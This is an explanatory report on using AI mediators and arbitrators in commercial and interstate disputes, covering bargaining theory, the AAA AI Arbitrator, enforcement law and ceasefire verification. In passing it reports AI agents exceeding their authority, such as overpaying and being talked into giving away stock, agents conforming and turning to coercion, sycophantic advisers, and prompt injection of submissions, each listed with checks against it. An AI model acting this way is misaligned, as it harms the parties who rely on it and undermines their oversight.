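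An AI agent can also act without authorisation. In a simulation described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer wanted to spend $500. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes a case with real goods, in which journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked an AI agent that ran a shop in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, though the losses were small.

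A mediator could also overstep by telling one party that the other has accepted, or by promising that the other will drop its lawsuit. The strongest protection is to give the mediator no way to bind anyone, and to require a named person on each side to approve every offer and the final terms. Human approval stops an agreement that a party plainly doesn't want, but it is much less reliable when the terms look acceptable and are worse than the party could have had, because the person approving them can't see the alternatives.

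### When everyone relies on the same model

Most of the failures described so far would be easier to catch if each party had an adviser that checked the mediator's work. This check is much less useful if the advisers run on the same model as the mediator.

Suppose two companies disagree about a contract clause with two possible readings, and an AI model picks the right one 80% of the time. If the mediator and each company's AI adviser make mistakes independently and all three agree, the chance that they are right is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%. If all three are copies that always give the same answer, the chance is still 80%. Both companies would believe that their own adviser had confirmed the reading, and neither would have a reason to object.

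Copies of one model may also agree too readily with each other. Emergence AI, a start-up, ran simulated societies of ten agents each. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* reports that in the society where every agent ran on Claude, the agents voted on 58 proposals and agreed 98% of the time. The researchers called this "rubber-stamp" conformity, but the evidence is weak because they ran only one society per model. *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI* (Donmez, 2026) reports that they also found that Claude agents who had committed no crimes among themselves took up theft and coercion in a society with other models. Testing a mediator alone may therefore not show how it will behave with the advisers it meets.

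If only one party's adviser uses the same model as the mediator, the mediator might prefer that party's submissions, because language models tend to favour text they wrote. *Fairness or Fluency?* and *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) both cite research by Panickssery and colleagues on this effect, and *Before Bringing It Up* cautions that it need not hold for every pair of models from the same company. If both advisers use the mediator's model, the preference should roughly cancel out, but the shared mistakes remain.

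Models from different companies are a better check, but they aren't fully independent because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, by the venture capital firm a16z, describes a test of four shopping agents. When one agent picked a product, there was a 73% chance that at least one other picked it too. The agents may have agreed partly because the product was good. Still, two companies shouldn't treat agreement between three models as three separate opinions. For a clause worth millions, a lawyer who reads it without seeing the models' answers is a more independent check.

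### When one side has a stronger negotiator

A neutral mediator doesn't make a negotiation equal if one side has a much better AI system to prepare its case, answer proposals and judge when to hold out. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them. Every agent used Opus 4.5 in two versions of the market, and some used the smaller Haiku 4.5 in the other two. People with Opus agents completed more deals and got better prices. Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace* reports Anthropic's finding that people with Haiku agents "didn't seem to notice" their worse deals.

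The difference isn't always large. In the simulated retail negotiations that Stanford HAI describes, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. Even 2% would matter to a supplier with thin margins, especially if it recurred in every contract. A later Yale analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations compared five leading models, but the announcement summarised in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) names neither the models nor the winner.

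The strongest negotiator may be a specialised program rather than the largest language model. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which nine language models competed with nine specialised negotiation programs. Against the two strongest programs, one that calculated the best offer and one that had learned to imitate good offers, the language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One language model found a match only 2.5% of the time because it kept missing the 90-second reply limit. The language models had at most 72 billion parameters, so leading models might have done better.

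A mediator can pass such an advantage on or reduce it. If it mainly relays proposals, the side with the better program will usually write the better ones. If it suggests terms itself, based on what both sides value, the quality of their bargaining matters less, but the stronger program can still choose the evidence and rehearse the wording. Using the same adviser on both sides would equalise their strength but create the shared-model problem. Comparable advisers from different developers would avoid both problems, if the weaker party can afford one and takes the time to brief it. The market in *Project Swap* fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

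A right to leave gives the weaker side some protection. In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, every agent's instructions allowed it to walk away. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had orders to win by ruthless tactics. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents left so often that this agent struggled to gain much for itself. But a party leaves only if it recognises that the terms are bad, and the people with Haiku agents apparently didn't recognise that theirs were.

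### Persuasion by the mediator

A mediator can also steer the parties with arguments that are neither false nor rude. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their own topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

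Mediators have to persuade, since some parties need to hear that their case is weak, but their persuasion can also favor one side. In the example from Fearon's theory, any share for A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than a fight. A mediator that talks them into 52 prevents the fight as well as one that talks them into 68, but leaves B 16 points better off. Neither side has an obvious reason to complain, because both agreed freely and did better than by fighting.

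The right to leave keeps each side from accepting less than it thinks a fight would bring, but the mediator can influence that belief. If the mediator convinces A that its chance of winning is 0.5 when it is really 0.6, A will value a fight at 40 instead of 50 and may accept 45, leaving it worse off than if it had walked out.

Parties might reduce this influence by limiting an AI mediator to human reply speed and message length, though they would then get less help from it in a complicated dispute. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the AI's advantage came from supplying large amounts of information quickly, and coached experts could match an AI system under similar limits. The experiments covered persuasion on public issues and for charity, and a company with its own lawyers may be harder to sway.

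Before the mediation starts, each party can also write down the least it would accept and why, and have its own adviser examine any later change. To protect the division of the gains, the parties can agree on a principle in advance, such as an equal split of what they gain by avoiding a fight, and let a fixed program apply it. The language model would then only explain the result. This works for money, but many disputes involve interests that nobody has put into numbers.

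| Condition | Failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A party controls the evidence | The mediator relies on false or selective documents | Stop when the model records a doubt; require answers to both sides' questions |
| A party can rehearse on the mediator or an imitation | Wording tuned to the model raises its assessment | Average several models, or draw one by lot after filing |
| Only the mediator reads a submission | Prompt injection goes unnoticed | Independent reviewer; separate copies for each party |
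| The mediator hears one side first or last | Order or sycophancy shifts the terms | Joint deadline; rerun with order and names swapped |
| The operator controls the model and records | Hidden instructions, silent updates or missing runs | Repeated test cases; logs with fingerprints sent to both sides |
| The mediator can make commitments | It agrees to terms that nobody authorised | Limits in code; human approval on both sides |
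| Mediator and advisers share a model | Everyone makes the same mistake | Different developers; a human who hasn't seen the models' answers |
| One side has a much stronger negotiator | The other accepts poor terms without noticing | Comparable advisers; a right to leave |
| The mediator is highly persuasive | It shifts the terms or a party's view of its alternatives | Minimum terms written beforehand; limits on length and speed |

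## Disputes between firms, where agreements can be enforced

Two firms that settle can sign a contract that a court will enforce. That removes most of the commitment problem, which in Fearon's account can push two states into war even when neither is hiding information from the other. But a court enforces only terms that both firms have accepted. If each firm hides the worst terms it would accept, they may never reach an agreement.

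### The deals that enforcement can't rescue

Suppose one firm could end a patent dispute by buying the patent from the other. The most the buyer would pay is v, and the least the seller would accept is c, both in units of $10 million. Each figure is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. Each firm knows only its own figure. A sale is worthwhile whenever v exceeds c, which happens half the time. If every worthwhile sale took place, the two firms together would gain an average of 1/6 per dispute.

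In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can achieve this if participation is voluntary and no outsider adds money. Voluntary here means that each firm, already knowing its own figure, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. By the revelation principle, the theorem covers every possible procedure, including a long conversation run by a very capable language model.

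The proof depends on how much profit each firm must expect if it is to report its value honestly. A buyer can claim a slightly lower value and pay a little less, so an honest buyer's expected profit must rise with its value v, at a rate equal to its chance of getting the patent. If every worthwhile sale takes place, a buyer with value v gets the patent with probability v. Its expected profit must then be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, the seller's expected profit must average at least 1/6. Together the firms need at least 1/3, but the sales create only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to put in at least the other 1/6.

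The best voluntary procedure allows a sale only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. This prevents 44% of the worthwhile sales, but they are the least valuable, so the expected gain falls only from 1/6 (about 0.167) to 9/64 (about 0.141).

Two of the theorem's assumptions matter a great deal in lawsuits. One is that the firms may have no deal worth making. If each firm also had to pay 0.5 in legal fees when they failed to agree, the seller would always accept a price of 0.5 and the buyer would always pay it, so fixing the price at 0.5 would settle every dispute. With lower fees, some disputes that both sides should settle will still go to trial.

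The other assumption is that each firm can still refuse after learning its own figure. An enforceable contract can remove that option. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979) that full efficiency is possible if the parties commit before they learn their figures. In the example, the firms could agree at the outset that the patent changes hands whenever the buyer reports the higher figure, and that the buyer pays the seller 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2 whether or not the patent changes hands. Each firm then does best by reporting truthfully, and each expects to gain 1/12 when it signs. But a buyer whose value turns out to be below about 0.41 expects to lose money, and would leave if a court didn't hold it to the contract. Enforcement is therefore most useful to firms that choose their procedure in the original contract, before either knows how strong its position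 will be.

An AI mediator that can read a firm's accounts may also reduce the problem, because a figure the mediator can verify is no longer secret.

### Blind bidding

Since the 1990s, online services such as Cybersettle have used programs that follow a fixed rule to mediate claims for money, many of them against insurers. In blind bidding, the claimant enters the lowest sum it would take and the insurer enters the highest it would pay, and neither sees the other's figure. If the insurer's figure is at least as high as the claimant's, the program settles the claim halfway between the two. Otherwise there is no deal, and the parties can try again or negotiate in some other way.

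Each side's bid affects the price, so both have a reason to misstate their limits. Suppose the insurer would pay up to $60,000, and the claimant honestly enters a minimum that could be anything from $0 to $100,000. If the insurer enters $60,000, it gains $9,000 on average. If it enters $40,000, it settles less often but pays less when it does, and its average gain rises to $12,000.

When both sides shade their bids, they miss some settlements that would have benefited both. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) works out how parties would bid under this rule. If each side's true limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100,000, then in one equilibrium the insurer enters two thirds of its limit plus $8,333, and the claimant enters two thirds of its minimum plus $25,000.

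| Insurer's true limit | Claimant's true minimum | Insurer enters | Claimant enters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | $30,000 | $68,333 | $45,000 | Settlement at $56,667 |
| $70,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 | $51,667 | Settlement at $53,333 |
| $60,000 | $40,000 | $48,333 | $51,667 | No settlement |

The parties settle only if the insurer's true limit is at least $25,000 above the claimant's. The best voluntary procedure requires the same one-quarter margin, so in this example no mediator could improve on blind bidding at its best. But the rule also has worse equilibria. If the insurer always enters $0 and the claimant always enters $100,000, neither can gain by changing its bid alone, and they never settle. Some services also settle a claim when the two bids are within an agreed distance of each other, but parties who know this can shade their bids by more.

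An insurer and a law firm that face each other over hundreds of similar claims can do better. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), Jackson and Sonnenschein showed how to limit exaggeration by restricting how often each side can make a given report. If the most the insurer would pay is low in about a third of cases, the rules let it report a low maximum in only a third of them. If it exaggerates in one case, it has one fewer low report to use when its maximum really is low. As the number of cases grows, the parties come close to capturing all the possible gains. The method works only if the cases are independent of each other and both sides know how often each kind of case occurs.

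### Programs that act for both sides

After blind bidding, the parties still have to carry out the settlement themselves. *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies an intermediary that the parties can authorise to act for them. Monderer and Tennenholtz called it a mediator, although it controls the actions of any party that signs up. It can't force a party to do so.

Suppose two firms are suing each other over patents, and each can withdraw its suit or keep suing. If both withdraw, each gets 3. If both keep suing, each gets 1. If only one withdraws, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. In this prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better if it keeps suing, no matter what the other does, so both end up with 1.

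Either firm can now also authorise a program to decide for it. If both firms do, the program withdraws both suits. If only one does, the program continues that firm's suit. The table gives a firm's payoff for each of its choices.

| | Other firm delegates | Other firm withdraws by itself | Other firm keeps suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Keep suing | 1 | 5 | 1 |

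If the other firm delegates, a firm gets 3 by delegating, 1 by suing and 0 by withdrawing, so both firms delegating is an equilibrium. Delegating is also never worse than suing, because the program protects a firm that delegates alone. The firms could still both keep suing, since neither gains by being the only one to delegate.

All of this requires the program to control the suits. Each firm could place a signed withdrawal in escrow, with instructions that the program file both or neither. A contract would have to stop either firm from taking its document back or bringing the same claim again. The program still couldn't stop a firm from starting a new suit over a different patent to get 5 instead of 3. To deter that, each firm could leave a deposit that it would lose if caught. The deposit would have to be worth more than 2 if the other firm was certain to discover the breach, and more than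 4 if it had only an even chance of doing so.

This example needs no AI, because "both" and "only one" are easy to program. Many commercial promises, such as a promise to deliver software that works properly, are less clear. A language model could judge whether a firm has kept such a promise, but forged evidence and prompt injection would then do more damage than in mediation, because the program would release the money without anyone's approval.

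The program can also learn its rule through training, so nobody has to write it by hand. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained such an intermediary alongside the agents it could act for. It learned to raise the agents' total reward, subject to constraints that gave each of them a reason to keep delegating. The experiments used small games of this kind, in which everyone's payoffs are known, so they don't show that the method would work for a contract dispute.

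### The AI Arbitrator

The most developed commercial system is the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association, a large American provider of arbitration. It belongs to the form in which a human arbitrator signs an award drafted by software. According to the association's description in *AI Arbitrator* and its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a case runs as follows:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the association refunds the fee, and the case moves to ordinary arbitration if the firms' contract provides for that.
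2. The parties take turns to submit arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each turn. There is no hearing.
3. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and each party checks that it has summarised its own material correctly.
4. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster. The arbitrator discloses any conflict of interest, and the parties can object.
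5. The AI writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues. Both parties comment on it.
6. The arbitrator reviews the key issues, the AI analyses them, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
7. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, then signs it.

The parties see only the signed award, not the AI's draft or its analysis of the key issues, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed. Once the award is issued, they can ask only for corrections of clerical, typing or calculation errors.

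The association launched the system in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties, and now offers it for other commercial disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. In May 2026, the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* reported a claim limit of $25,000. The association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 restrict the system to claims for money and exclude binding arbitration in California.

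The developers trained the system on more than 1,500 of the association's construction awards, with expert-labelled examples, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*. These awards may be a poor guide to other commercial disputes. Omer Er, a lawyer quoted in Mealey's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, says that training on past awards can carry over past arbitrators' biases and make it harder for new legal arguments to succeed.

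The association's own figures, which it describes as early results, put the savings at 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. It doesn't say how many cases the figures cover, and they don't measure whether the awards were right. The $2,500 fee also limits who benefits, because it is a tenth of a $25,000 claim but half of a $5,000 one.

How carefully the human arbitrator reads the file matters more than the savings. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The $2,500 fee covers the association's administration and the arbitrator's pay. Even if all of it went to the arbitrator, it would pay for only five hours at $500 an hour. A lawyer writing on Mondaq points out that the association hasn't said how closely arbitrators must review a case, and asks what will happen when the work becomes routine.

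The software enforces part of the review. It is supposed to make arbitrators comment on the key issues before they move on to the amounts of an award, but an earlier version let them skip this step. The July release fixed that fault and another that made a binding award the default choice when a party filed a case. Other faults remained, including that the system sometimes failed to produce the analysis of key issues and sometimes wrongly indicated that a claimant had submitted no position statement. An arbitrator who relies on the summary might not notice such an error, though it would be obvious to one who reads the original documents.

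### Whether courts will enforce the result

Firms choose arbitration partly because they can enforce an award abroad. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign awards and can refuse only on a short list of grounds. A party that lost an AI-assisted arbitration might argue that it had no chance to answer something the AI introduced, that the procedure wasn't the one the parties had agreed to, or that an award written by software violates the enforcing country's public policy. Er expects some losing parties to claim that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision.

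The AI Arbitrator's rules weaken the complaint about procedure, because the parties agree at the start that the AI will make a "preliminary decision". Their consent helps less against the public policy argument, which a court can raise regardless of what they agreed. According to the National Law Review, no court had ruled on whether such an award is enforceable as of May 2026. No challenge to one appears to have become public since.

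The closest precedent comes from Quebec, where an arbitrator used AI without any such framework. In August 2025, he decided a dispute between a clinic and a health authority in the authority's favour, citing court decisions and legal writings that didn't exist and that an AI tool had apparently invented. In April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026) reports that the invented cases were central to the first arbitrator's reasoning, and that the court found he had in effect delegated the drafting of his reasons.

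The court didn't treat the use of AI as a ground for annulment in itself, as Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* explains. An arbitrator who had checked every citation would have been in a much stronger position. But part of the court's reasoning also applies to awards without invented cases. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the court held that a decision's legitimacy comes from the reasons of the person who made it, and that nobody else can supply those reasons afterwards. An arbitrator who signs a sound AI draft after a quick look could also fall short of that requirement.

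California has gone further with a statute, signed on 30 September 2026 and in force from 1 January 2027, that forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. Arbitrators who rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must first disclose this and, as far as practical, let the parties comment. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) leaves open whether consent, a narrow range of cases and human review will satisfy courts and legislatures that want a human decision. The wording is a problem for any system in which AI analyses the issues and drafts the award, because an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft has arguably already delegated part of the decision.

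In the European Union, the AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it helps a judge research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, or if it does similar work in alternative dispute resolution. The Act's recitals limit the second case to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. A system that drafts arbitral awards fits this description closely. A mediator that only helps two firms talk probably doesn't, though the distinction is unclear because a settlement they sign also has legal effects. The Act exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, which might include a tool that sorts documents.

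Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category. The Act can also cover a provider outside the EU if people use its system's output there, so an American service that drafts an award for a German firm may be covered.

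Most arbitral institutions have been slower to write rules. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) compared the arbitration rules of four leading bodies, including the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and the London Court of International Arbitration, and found no express provisions on AI. *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* (Bolado, 2026) reports that the ICC will soon publish a framework that allows AI tools but leaves the decision with the arbitrator. Firms can themselves specify in their contract what the arbitrator may use AI for and what they must disclose.

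A mediated settlement is harder to enforce abroad than an arbitration award. In most countries it is an ordinary contract, so a firm whose opponent stops paying has to sue for breach. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, in force since 2020, lets a firm enforce an international settlement directly, but far fewer countries have joined it than the New York Convention, which covers arbitration awards. The Singapore Convention defines mediation as a process in which a "third person" without power to impose a solution helps the parties, and it is unclear whether a program counts as a third person. A firm must also prove that the settlement came from mediation, normally with the mediator's signature or a statement from the institution that ran the process.

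Firms can avoid most of this uncertainty by having a human mediator supervise the program and sign the settlement. If arbitration has already begun, they can also ask the arbitrator to record the settlement as an award, which they can enforce under the New York Convention. The AI Arbitrator's rules allow this sequence, since the parties can agree to pause a case for up to 30 days, or longer, to try mediation.

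### When each side brings its own forecast

Even with a good mediator and an enforceable contract, two firms won't settle if each expects to do much better in court. According to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers complain that clients' own use of AI is making this problem more common. They describe clients who arrive with unrealistic expectations and wrong or irrelevant case law, and who second-guess their lawyers more often. These are the impressions of lawyers, who have an interest in the matter because a client who trusts a chatbot may trust them less. But AI could plausibly have this effect, since a client usually gives an AI adviser one side of the story, and such advisers tend to agree with their users.

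Suppose a claim is worth $1 million if it succeeds, and a trial would cost each firm $100,000. A neutral reader of both firms' files would give the claimant a 50% chance of winning. If both firms believed this, the claimant would accept anything above $400,000 and the defendant would pay anything up to $600,000. Now suppose each firm asks an AI adviser that has seen only that firm's documents. The claimant hears that its chance is 65%, and the defendant hears that the claimant's chance is 35%. The claimant then wants at least $550,000, while the defendant will pay at most $450,000.

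The firms in this example fail to settle because their forecasts differ by $300,000, which is more than the $200,000 they would save in fees. Neither firm has lied or is hiding its strength. To help them settle, a mediator has to change at least one of the forecasts, not just relay offers.

AI can also bring the parties' expectations closer together. The Jax Daily Record's *AI and mediation* recommends showing verdict statistics to a party that insists on an unrealistic figure. Whether a forecast helps or hinders depends largely on whose documents went into it.

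The American Arbitration Association announced its Resolution Simulator in March 2026. The simulator applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's description of a dispute and returns a non-binding simulated decision. In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the association presents it as a tool for planning and preparing for settlement talks. It can show a firm the gaps in its own argument, which may lower its expectations. But it can't weigh a document that only the other side has, so two firms could each use it honestly and end up further from agreement.

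The simulator also gives parties a legitimate way to rehearse, which again favours those with many similar claims. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) advises firms to organise their submissions so that an AI can read them easily, and suggests using the simulator for a trial run. The association could limit the number of runs or use a different model for real cases.

Firms that want a forecast based on both sides' files can already use the AI Arbitrator, whose rules let them agree at the start that the award will be only advisory and that neither will cite it in later proceedings. The lawyer writing on Mondaq doubts that anyone would pay for a machine's advisory opinion when an experienced mediator, perhaps a retired judge, could give a better one. He may be right about large disputes, but in a small one a shared forecast could be worth $2,500 if it saved both sides a trial, which would require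 both to believe it.

There is little evidence on how accurate such forecasts are. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* presents a series of prompts that instruct a language model to read a summary of a dispute, list the possible results at trial, estimate their probabilities, and suggest a settlement. In tests on twelve past disputes, with the names removed, every suggestion fell within 10% of the amount the parties had settled for.

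The result is striking, but the author reports it himself, is building a service based on the method, and got it only after careful work on the prompts. If he adjusted them while looking at the same twelve disputes, the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on others. The amount two parties settled for is also not necessarily fair, since it partly reflects which of them was better able to wait. He doubts that firms would yet accept a figure from an AI, and suggests starting with interim decisions in construction disputes. These bind the parties while work continues, but a court or arbitrator can later overturn them.

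A human mediator can also use AI to give both sides the same picture of the evidence. The American Arbitration Association's *AI in the Mediation Room* describes a dispute over three highway contracts, in which a contractor claimed more than $34 million and talks had stalled for over a year. The mediator used AI to find the main disagreements in 60,000 pages of documents and to prepare up to ten questions for each side. Each side could amend the questions before the other saw them, and both then answered them in writing. They settled for $20 million after two days of mediation.

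The association chose this case for its own magazine, and nobody knows what would have happened without the AI. A skilled mediator who had asked the same questions after months of reading might have reached the same settlement. The software plausibly reduced the work of finding those questions, which matters most in disputes with more documents than either side's negotiators can read.

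## Disputes between states, where nothing can be enforced

A court can make a firm pay for breaking a settlement, but no court has that power over a government that breaks a peace agreement. States have taken more than 30 territorial disputes to international tribunals since the First World War, and they brought 427 trade disputes to the World Trade Organization between 1995 and 2011. But the losing state must still choose whether to comply or face whatever pressure other governments are willing to apply. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, give these counts and treat such proceedings as closer to mediation than to arbitration.

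Governments also accept mediators in much more dangerous disputes, including nearly half of the international crises from 1990 to 2001. That figure comes from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which much of the research on this subject uses.

### Agreements that fail later

Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003), in *Mediating International Crises*, found that crises with a mediator more often involved compromise, were more likely to end in agreement, and tended to leave less long-term tension than crises without one.

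Kyle Beardsley is less optimistic about the long term. In *Agreement without Peace?* (Beardsley, 2008), he used crises from 1918 to 2001 to test the idea that mediation helps at first and does harm later. A mediator helps the two sides find terms they both accept, but also gives them what he calls artificial incentives to sign, such as the approval of a powerful government. Once the mediator's influence fades and the sides' demands change, the agreement may be less durable than one they would have reached on their own.

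Part of this pattern may come from which disputes get mediated. Menninga notes that mediation tends to go to the most difficult cases, those the parties can't settle between themselves. If a mediator helps some of these parties reach agreements they otherwise wouldn't have reached, those agreements are likely to be fragile. Mediated agreements would then fail more often on average, even if mediation didn't weaken any of them.

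According to *The Mediation Dilemma*, The National's review of Beardsley's later book on mediation, he argues that intrusive outsiders can stop the two sides from learning on the battlefield what terms they should accept. But he concedes that mediation can be the better choice even when it makes the long-term prospects for peace grim.

Unlike a human mediator, who may lose interest or leave office, an AI mediator could keep working on an agreement for decades and help the parties revise it as their demands changed. But it would replace only the human mediator's attention. The influence that fades in Beardsley's account often comes from money and military power, which a program doesn't have.

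### What a powerful mediator adds

Suppose again that A and B dispute a prize worth 100 and that attacking first brings an advantage. A expects 65 from striking first and B expects 45. Together they need 110 to stay at peace, so no division of the prize satisfies both, however well a mediator presents it. A powerful state can close the gap in several ways:

| What the mediator adds | A needs at least | B needs at least | Left to divide |
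|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 | 45 | −10 |
| A payment of 6 to each side while peace lasts | 59 | 39 | 2 |
| A penalty of 6 for whoever attacks first | 59 | 39 | 2 |
| Troops between the armies, which remove the advantage of striking first | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The payments cost the mediator 12. The penalty costs nothing if it works, but both sides have to believe the mediator would impose it. In this example, the troops allow the widest range of deals because they remove the reason to attack first.

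The example also shows how Beardsley's artificial incentives could work. If the mediator stops paying or withdraws its troops, the two sides again need 110 between them, and at least one does better by attacking, although neither has changed its demands. The 1979 treaty between Egypt and Israel, which followed Jimmy Carter's mediation at Camp David, has lasted with support of this kind. The United States gave both countries large amounts of aid and since 1982 has contributed troops to the force that observes the Sinai. This case alone can't show whether the treaty would have lasted without that support.

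The opposing view is that pressure produces worse agreements. Hörner and colleagues quote the social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who wrote in 1958 that a settlement won through leverage may not last long, because the parties comply with the mediator without changing their own attitudes.

Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, found some support for both views. They compared three styles of mediation: facilitation, which helps the parties communicate; formulation, which proposes terms; and manipulation, which uses rewards and threats. Manipulation did most to produce formal agreements and calm the immediate crisis, while facilitation did most to reduce tension afterwards. An AI system can facilitate and formulate, but it can't manipulate unless a government backs it with rewards and threats. This suggests that an AI system might be least useful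 when a war is about to start. The study doesn't show that an AI system would match the lasting effect of human facilitators, which may come from their personal standing or from their working in easier crises.

The evidence for guarantees is stronger in civil wars. Barbara Walter, in *Committing to Peace* (2002), found that the parties almost always went back to war unless an outsider enforced or verified the terms, and that negotiations almost always succeeded when an outsider helped carry out the agreement. But rebels usually have to disarm as part of the peace, which leaves them exposed if the government cheats. States keep their armies and can defend themselves, so they may need less outside protection.

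Mediators can also take some of the blame for an unpopular concession. *Pain, pressure and political cover* (Beardsley, 2010) gives this as one reason leaders ask for mediation, because an intermediary can obscure who is responsible for a disappointing result or signal that compromise was prudent. A program might provide some of this cover if the public regarded it as expert and neutral. But a president who gave up territory and cited a software recommendation would probably face more anger than one who cited a respected UN envoy.

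### Whether the prospect of mediation encourages arming

Governments may take more risks if they expect outsiders to prevent wars. In a 2012 draft, Meirowitz and colleagues argued that a mediator following fixed rules need not encourage states to arm. In the 2019 version, they added that direct peace talks can encourage so much arming that war becomes more likely overall.

The same numbers as before can illustrate their argument. War shrinks the prize from 1 to 0.7, and a strong side always beats a weak one. Suppose a side can become strong by arming, at a cost of 0.125. Without talks, a strong side gets 0.7 from a weak opponent and an average of 0.35 from fighting a strong one. A weak side gets 0.5 from a weak opponent and 0.3 from a strong one. If each side arms with probability 1/2, being strong is worth 0.525 on average and being weak 0.4. The difference equals the cost of arming, so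 neither side gains by arming more or less often. War breaks out when both sides are strong, which happens 25% of the time.

Now suppose direct talks prevent one in ten of the fights between two strong sides. If nothing else changed, the risk of war would fall to 22.5%. But strong sides now lose less when they meet each other, so arming becomes more attractive. Each side arms more often until the greater chance of meeting another strong side cancels the benefit. At that point, each side arms with probability 5/9, and the risk of war is about 28%.

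| | Chance that a side arms | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% |
| Direct talks that prevent a tenth of fights between strong sides | 56% | 28% |
| The best fixed-rule mediator | 44% | 16% |

The mediator does better because its secrecy protects weak sides, which leaves less to gain from arming.

The result for direct talks holds in this example only if the cost of arming is between about 0.114 and 0.14. The mediator's advantage depends on the same rule that failed to increase peace in the laboratory. The table therefore doesn't predict how real governments would respond to an AI mediator. It does show that a drop in the number of crises that turn into war is an incomplete measure of success, because the crises may become more dangerous.

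Outsiders who use force may create stronger incentives of this kind. *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2022) concludes that natural forms of intervention are largely self-defeating because of the incentives they create, although some other forms can do much more good. The 2019 paper also cites evidence from Alan Kuperman that weaker groups have started conflicts because they expected foreign armies to help them. An AI mediator with no army behind it wouldn't create that expectation.

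### Keeping a ceasefire from unravelling

No court enforces a ceasefire, so each side usually enforces it by threatening to retaliate if the other breaks it. The threat deters violations only if both sides can tell when one has occurred. An explosion might be an attack, an old mine or an accident in an ammunition store. An intermediary that can establish the cause quickly may prevent retaliation, even if it has no power over either army.

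Suppose both sides keep the ceasefire, but 5% of daily reports wrongly show a violation, and each false report triggers retaliation. The chance of 30 days without retaliation is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21%. If an intermediary checks each report and cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the chance rises to 0.995<sup>30</sup>, or about 86%.

The improvement depends on both sides believing the checker. If they ignore half of its findings that a report was false, the daily risk of mistaken retaliation is 2.75%, and the chance of a quiet month falls to 43%. Over a longer period even a good checker isn't enough:

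| | 30 quiet days | A quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 21% | Almost none |
| Checking, with half of the findings disbelieved | 43% | Almost none |
| Checking, with all findings believed | 86% | 16% |
| No checking, but retaliation only after reports on two days running | 93% | 42% |
| Checking, and the same two-day rule | 99.9% | 99% |

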